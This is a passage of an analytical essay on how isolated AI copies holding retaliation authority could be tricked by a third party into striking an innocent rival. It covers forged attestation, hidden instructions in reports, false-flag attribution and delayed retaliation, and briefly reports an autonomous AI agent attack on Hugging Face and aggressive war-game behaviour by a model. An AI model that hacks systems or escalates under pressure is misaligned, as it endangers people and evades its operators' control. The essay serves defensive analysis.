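Unlike a submarine captain, an AI system can be duplicated. If C duplicates Copy 4 along with its signing key, both systems can sign as Copy 4, and no one can tell them apart by their signatures. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it helps, because C must then steal the chip.

Much of the work on identity for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 adapts the tokens that already let one program act for a user on a website. A token can record who delegated authority to the agent, what the agent may do and when the permission ends. Tokens usually expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless, and the agent gets a new one from an online service. An isolated copy can't reach that service, so A would have to issue tokens that last as long as the isolation might, which gives up most of the protection. A valid token also doesn't show that the agent is still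 doing what its owner wanted. If hidden text in a report misleads Copy 4, it will act on the false instruction with valid credentials.

Remote attestation is meant to prove which software a machine is running. It works roughly as follows:

1. As the machine starts, a protected part of its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, which can include the model's weights.
2. A sends a random challenge.
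3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the challenge with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
4. A compares the fingerprint with the version it approved.

If this works, A can detect that C has replaced or retrained the model in Copy 4. The other copies could run the same check before accepting its reports. But the fingerprint covers only what the system was designed to measure. An approved model still passes if it receives false sensor data or has a weakness that C has learned to exploit.

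The proof also depends on the chip's security. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from modern server processors with a device that cost under $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. With such a key, an attacker can forge proof that a machine is running software that it is not. The attack requires physical access, which C would have if it had captured a remote site. A could not warn the other copies after losing contact with them.

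### Provenance marks on pictures and broadcasts

A copy that watches public news could look for provenance marks. Under the main industry standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The record shows whether the file has changed since the last signature.

The absence of a mark means little, because most genuine footage has none and many websites remove the record when someone uploads a file. Similarly, an image without an AI company's watermark may still be generated, since C could use a generator that adds none. A valid mark also doesn't prove that the scene was real. C could use a camera that adds the mark to photograph a screen. It might also find a flaw in the camera, as a photographer did in 2025 when he got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture that it had not taken. Nikon suspended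 the service and revoked the certificates, but an isolated copy would not have received the revocation and would have kept accepting them.

These marks could still help a copy that uses broadcasts only as evidence that A exists. If a broadcaster signed its programmes with the date and time, the copy could tell a live bulletin from an old recording, a distinction the British captain listening to Radio 4 has to make by ear.

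## Identifying the attacker, waiting, and asking the rival

A copy can authenticate every reading it receives and still strike the wrong country. Suppose C really does black out A's cities. A's sensors sign accurate records of the damage, the links fail, and Copy 3 correctly concludes that somebody has attacked A. But the records do not show who caused the blackout, and Copy 3's orders name B as the only target.

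### Missile tracks, debris and malware

How quickly and reliably investigators can name an attacker depends mostly on the weapon.

| Evidence | Time needed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile track | Minutes | The launch point | Who fired, if the missile came from the open sea |
| Debris from a nuclear explosion | Days to weeks | The bomb material and something about the design | Who set the bomb off |
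| Malicious software | Days for the first clues, sometimes years for a confident public finding | The attacker's tools, habits and servers | Whether the attacker planted the clues |

A missile track is hard to fake without a real missile, provided nobody has altered the data. Evidence from debris takes longer because somebody has to collect the debris and a laboratory has to analyse it. After North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, American intelligence took a week to confirm from debris that the explosion was nuclear, even though everybody already knew which country to look at. To trace a bomb of unknown origin, the laboratory would also need samples of known origin for comparison. Even a perfect match would only show who made the material, which C might have stolen.

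Cyber investigation is the slowest kind and the easiest to mislead, which is a problem for A if its copies have to respond to cyberattacks. Shakarian, Simari and colleagues (2014), in *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare*, explain that clues take effort to find and false ones are easy to plant. They propose a program that separates observations from conclusions. It assigns a probability to observations such as "This malware contains a hint that country X made it", then compares the arguments for and against conclusions such as "Country X carried out the attack" until one argument defeats the others. It also shows the analyst the reasoning behind the result.

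The program works with ranges of probability, partly because clues may not be independent. Suppose the case against B depends on two claims: the attack came through a certain network (80% to 100% likely), and B's government controlled that network at the time (70% to 90%). If Copy 3 doesn't know how the claims are related, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Multiplying the midpoints would give 72%, which is much more precise than the evidence allows. Under A's 90% standard, the copy shouldn't strike whether it uses the range or the single figure.

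### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

Olympic Destroyer, the software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, is the best-documented attempt to make a cyberattack look like someone else's. It hit thousands of computers that supported the Games on 9 February, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Within days, researchers had found features in it that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia.

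Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, went through these clues and found none of them conclusive:

- The program erased only the beginning of large files, as malware from North Korea's Lazarus group had done. But descriptions of that malware were public, so anyone could have imitated it.
- It shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by a Chinese group. But that tool was based on a free program that anyone can download.
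- One function had previously appeared only in the tools of another Chinese group.
- It contained unused pieces of code connected with NotPetya, a destructive program of 2017. Talos thought these were probably a trap for analysts, though they could also have been left over from an abandoned feature.

Britain and the United States attribute NotPetya to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which they also blame for the Olympic attack. So a clue that looked planted may have pointed to the real attacker. A copy that learned to dismiss every suspicious clue could clear B even when B was guilty.

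The most elaborate clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's standard tools leave an undocumented record, called the Rich header, in the programs they build, showing which tools were used. Securelist's *The devil’s in the Rich header*, from the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that the header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus malware. But the header indicated Visual Studio 6, while the program contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the header from the older malware. Kaspersky also found a second version of the program, uploaded from France to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. It had a genuine header, apparently because the attackers forgot to replace it in their hurry.

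Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February, four days after the attack. They thought it was too good to be true and did not accuse anyone. The next day, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) also raised the possibility of a false flag. Later that month, unnamed American intelligence officials blamed the GRU in the Washington Post, according to IBTimes UK's *Did Russia hack the Olympics?*. Official public accusations came 32 months after the attack, on 19 October 2020. That day, the United States announced charges against six GRU officers, which remain unproven. The indictment alleges that the officers wrote the code to look like the Lazarus Group's, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), published the same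 day, put the probability that the GRU was responsible at 95% or higher.

Investigators therefore needed only days to doubt the false trail but much longer to name a culprit in public. Doubt is enough for A's purposes, because a copy that is allowed to strike only B doesn't need to know who attacked, only that B might not have done it.

An isolated copy could do some of Kaspersky's work. Checking a header against the code that follows it requires only the file and some knowledge of Microsoft's tools, and A could store a library of older malware at each site. But the copy could not look for a second version uploaded in France or get access to a server at a Korean hotel, as Kaspersky did. A partial investigation might be worse than none if the library lets the copy notice a resemblance to B's malware that it cannot test.

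The Olympic case probably makes exposure look easier than it is, because researchers can only study false flags that have been exposed. Talos adds that intelligence services, which may have the best evidence, are often the least willing to share it because they fear revealing their sources.

Those responsible for an attack can be slow to recognise it too. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its computers. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and on 20 July found that its own agents were the likely source. B's government could likewise sincerely but wrongly deny responsibility for an attack.

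### Waiting for a forgery to fail

If investigators need days to see through a false trail, the simplest protection is to wait that long before retaliating. The sceptics about catalytic war relied on this kind of delay. Waiting makes the deception harder for C, which has to keep it going the whole time.

Take a copy that has received alarms from two sensors within C's reach and is 15% confident that B has attacked, which is odds of about 0.18 to 1. Suppose that if A is unharmed, it has a 20% chance each day of getting a correction through to the copy, by repairing a link or sending somebody to the site. If B has destroyed A, no correction will come. After n days of silence,

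odds that B attacked = 0.18 ÷ 0.8^n

The copy reaches 90% confidence on day 18. By then A will have corrected about 98% of forgeries. Evidence that was far too weak to justify retaliation on the first day can therefore justify it by day 18.

This works only if A can reach the copy. With a 2% chance per day of doing so, the copy would need 194 days of silence to reach the same confidence, and with no chance at all it would never reach it. The worst case is a copy that uses a figure of 20% when C has secretly reduced the true chance to 2%. About 70% of forgeries would then still be uncorrected on day 18, and the copy would strike with a true confidence of only about 21%. A should therefore choose a pessimistic figure based on what a determined enemy could do to its repair crews rather than on ordinary breakdowns.

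More time also brings more misleading information. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to an account of her findings reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, the warnings that looked unmistakable afterwards had been ambiguous at the time, and plenty of evidence supported every wrong interpretation. A copy that collects reports for 18 days could easily find support for whatever it had already concluded. In the calculation above, its confidence rises only because A has failed to make contact, so A could order the copy to ignore new reports against B during the wait unless they come from a sensor that C can't reach.

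### Capture, breakdown and old knowledge

A copy can retaliate only if it survives the wait. The table assumes that a real attack sets off both sensors 90% of the time, that all five copies receive the same alarms, and that a single surviving copy can do the full damage to B. The daily risk of loss includes both capture and breakdown.

| Daily risk of losing a copy | Chance that one copy lasts 18 days | Chance that it answers a real attack | The same chance with five copies |
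|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3% | 58% | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.14 | 0.50 |

In the earlier examples, B held back if this chance was above 0.5 when the copies could do 200 in damage, or above 0.8 when they could do only 125. At a 5% daily risk, one copy wouldn't deter B in either case, but five would deter it in both. Extra copies therefore give A more time, provided that B can't find them all in the same way and that they don't all break down from the same fault. But they also make a forgery more likely to deceive at least one copy. If C cuts off all five and A has to correct each one separately, the chance that at least one is still deceived on day 18 is about 9%, compared with 2% for a single copy.

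If a copy is about to fail or be captured, it is safer for A to have it erase its keys and shut down than to let it strike early. Permission to strike early would give C a new and easy way to trigger an attack, by approaching the site or cutting off its power. It would also put the copy under the kind of deadline that made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive in Payne's war games. A loses some deterrence if the copy shuts down, but the table already includes that loss.

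The risk of a copy acting on outdated information is harder to quantify. During an 18-day wait, A and B might fight a short war and sign a ceasefire, or B's government might fall to opponents of the attack. A hospital might move onto a part of the grid that the copy plans to black out. The British submarine that carried John Major's letter into Tony Blair's term also had outdated orders, but its captain could listen to the news. A can limit the problem by setting both a first and a last day for retaliation. If a copy may strike only between day 18 and day 40, B can't be sure of escaping punishment, and a forgotten copy won't start a new war years later.

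Retaliation after 18 days might still deter B. Britain seems to think that slow retaliation can work, since its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. The prospect of losing cities within a month would deter a leader almost as much as the prospect of losing them today. But delay would weaken cyber retaliation, because B could use the time to repair the flaws that the copies planned to exploit. If the damage a copy can do shrinks by 2% a day, it falls from 200 to 139 after 18 days, and B would then hold back only if the chance of retaliation were above 0.72. One copy with a 1% daily risk of loss would give a chance of 0.75, which is just enough, but one with a 3% risk would fall short. Delay would weaken nuclear retaliation less, but mistaken nuclear retaliation would do far more harm.

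### What rivals have agreed to tell each other

During such a wait, the two governments could ask each other what had happened. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, to set up a direct line between their capitals. It carried typed messages instead of voices, which gave both sides an exact text and time to think. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* on 8 June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that US aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention.

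An agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war comes closest to addressing a forged attack. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. A country that kept these promises would tell its rival about an alarm while still unsure what it meant, giving the rival a chance to explain or to report something similar. But the agreement does not require the country to wait for an answer.

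The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War dealt with third countries more directly. It committed the United States and the Soviet Union to begin urgent consultations if relations between other countries seemed to risk a nuclear war between the two. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it, called it only "marginally useful". The agreement gave the two countries no new way to find out who was responsible for an attack.

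Later arrangements were more practical. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which exchange routine notices such as warnings of missile tests. They extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. A notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the warning screens, and in 1995 the notice about the Norwegian research rocket did not reach them. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share launch data from both countries' warning systems. With the centre running, C would have had to deceive both systems, and the officers could have compared their data in person. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the centre, relations deteriorated, and it never opened.

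The newest channel is still unfinished. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a line for incidents involving AI, or "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which otherwise largely match. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying that the two countries were creating the AI channel, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Presidents Xi and Trump met again on 19 November. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer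 China-US relations* (2026) mentions coordination on AI risks and keeping AI under human control, but not the opening of a channel.

Bessent said each country would use the new channel to report serious incidents involving its own models. That would help with an accident a government knows about. It would help less against C, because neither A nor B would have an incident of its own to report. The older promise to report signs of interference fits that case better, and the new channel could include a similar one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argues that if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

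A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. Beijing suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to revive it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new military working group on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November 2026. That November, the presidents of Russia, China and the United States also pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes relations between Washington and Beijing as still fragile. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Their institute's CATALINK project aims to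 build a communications system that would keep working during one.

### Getting a message to the copy

All of these channels connect governments, and none of them reach an isolated copy. If C cuts Copy 3's links, A and B can agree within an hour that neither has attacked the other, while Copy 3 continues towards day 18. Connecting the copy to the hotline would not solve this, because C could cut that line too. A permanent connection would also help B find the site.

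A copy that has lost contact with its owner may still be able to receive radio. A could give it the public keys of A, B and several neutral countries beforehand, and have it listen on many public frequencies. Any of these countries could then broadcast a signed statement that the copy could check without transmitting. C would have to block every broadcast the copy might receive, which is much harder than cutting a few private links.

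In a 1992 memo described by Zarate and Sokolski, Albert Wohlstetter suggested making the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine safer by giving several states a veto over access to them. Neutral countries could have a similar role for A's copies. If two of three neutral countries broadcast that they had detected no attack by B, the copy would have to hold back. A single neutral country would not be enough, because A has to choose it in advance and it might turn out to be C. B might also bribe or threaten the neutral countries before a real attack, so A could let their statements extend the wait but not cancel retaliation.

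B has to know which broadcasts the copies monitor. A can safely publish this, because a message that can only delay a strike does not help C.

### Evidence that a guilty rival could not supply

A signature can show that a denial came from B, but a guilty B would also sign a denial. If an innocent B would deny the attack 99% of the time and a guilty one 95% of the time, the denial lowers the odds of guilt by only about 4%.

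An expensive gesture isn't necessarily better. Suppose that B would lose 200 if the copy struck, and that a certain gesture would halve the chance of a strike from certainty to one half. B would then pay up to 100 for it, whether it was innocent or guilty. The gesture separates the two only if

cost to an innocent B < 100 < cost to a guilty B

So A should look for actions that would harm an innocent country much less than a guilty one. If B let A's experts into a military computer network, it might lose 40 in exposed secrets if it were innocent, but 150 if it were guilty, because the experts would find the attack software. Paying A a large sum would cost B the same either way, so it wouldn't show whether B was guilty.

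The strongest evidence B could offer is a fresh message from A. Once the two governments are in touch, A can sign an order to stand down and B can broadcast it from its own transmitters. The copy doesn't have to trust B, because the signature is A's. If B had destroyed A's government, it could produce such a message only with stolen keys or captured officials. Suppose the copy is 99% sure that A is gone, and that B has a 90% chance of delivering a genuine message if A still exists and a 1 in 10,000 chance of forging one if A does not. Receiving the message would cut the copy's confidence that A is gone from 99% to about 1%. B might still have attacked A without destroying its government, but in that case A's leaders can decide what to do, and the copy's authority lapses.

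This is also how a hotline could help an isolated copy, since A could send the message through its rival. The message needs the usual protection against replay, and the officials who sign it should be in different places so that B can't easily capture enough of them.

B could also prove that it has not used its missiles. If the two countries had installed sealed sensors at B's silos, like the seismic stations Sandia designed, those sensors could broadcast signed reports that every silo was still closed and full. If B had fired missiles from those silos, it could not produce such reports without defeating the seals. But the reports would cover only the silos B had declared, and they would not reveal a launch from a submarine.

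A cyberattack leaves no physical evidence, such as an empty missile silo, to show who launched it. B might release its computer logs to show that an intruder had used its network as a stepping stone, but it could have written those logs afterwards. B could partly fix this by sending a neutral country a short fingerprint of its logs every day, because a log rewritten later would no longer match its fingerprint. But B could still have left the attack out of the log in the first place, and an isolated copy would probably be unable to examine the logs anyway. The proof of B's innocence is therefore weakest for the kind of attack that C could stage most easily, which makes the proof that A still exists more important.

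### Deterring the third party

A's copies cannot deter C, because they are allowed to strike only B. Deterrence is therefore left to the two governments, which can raise both the chance of identifying C and what C would lose if identified. In the earlier example, C gained 100 from a war, lost 5 by making the attempt and lost another 400 if identified. If a forgery deceived a copy 80% of the time, C would try whenever the chance of identification was below about 19%. If A and B agreed in advance to pool their evidence after any unexplained attack, and this raised the chance from 5% to 20%, C would no longer gain from trying. The agreement would be particularly useful against a double-sided attack, which works only as long as the victims don't compare their evidence.

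The penalties for false flags have so far been modest. By the time the UK government publicly blamed the GRU for the Olympic attack, the GRU had also spied on the computers of people organising the 2020 Games in Tokyo. Britain, acting through the European Union, responded to the unit responsible with asset freezes and travel bans. Indicting officers who live in Russia adds little to those penalties. A state that caused a war this way would presumably face much worse, but it has no precedent to judge by.

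Some people have proposed banning cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. In his Modern War Institute article, Johnson objects that a ban among states would do little to stop groups outside government, or hackers a state secretly sponsors. Delay works better against a group that has nothing to lose from exposure. If A corrects 98% of forgeries before day 18, an attempt to deceive one copy costs C 5 for an expected gain of about 2. If C can cut off all five copies, the expected gain rises to about 9, so C might try after all unless reaching the extra copies costs at least 4 more.

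If A and B threaten to punish whoever set them against each other, they also create a new opportunity for deception, because a fourth country can plant evidence that C did it. A should therefore never give its copies authority to strike a suspected instigator. People can take months to establish who was responsible, as the Olympic investigators did, and lose nothing by waiting.
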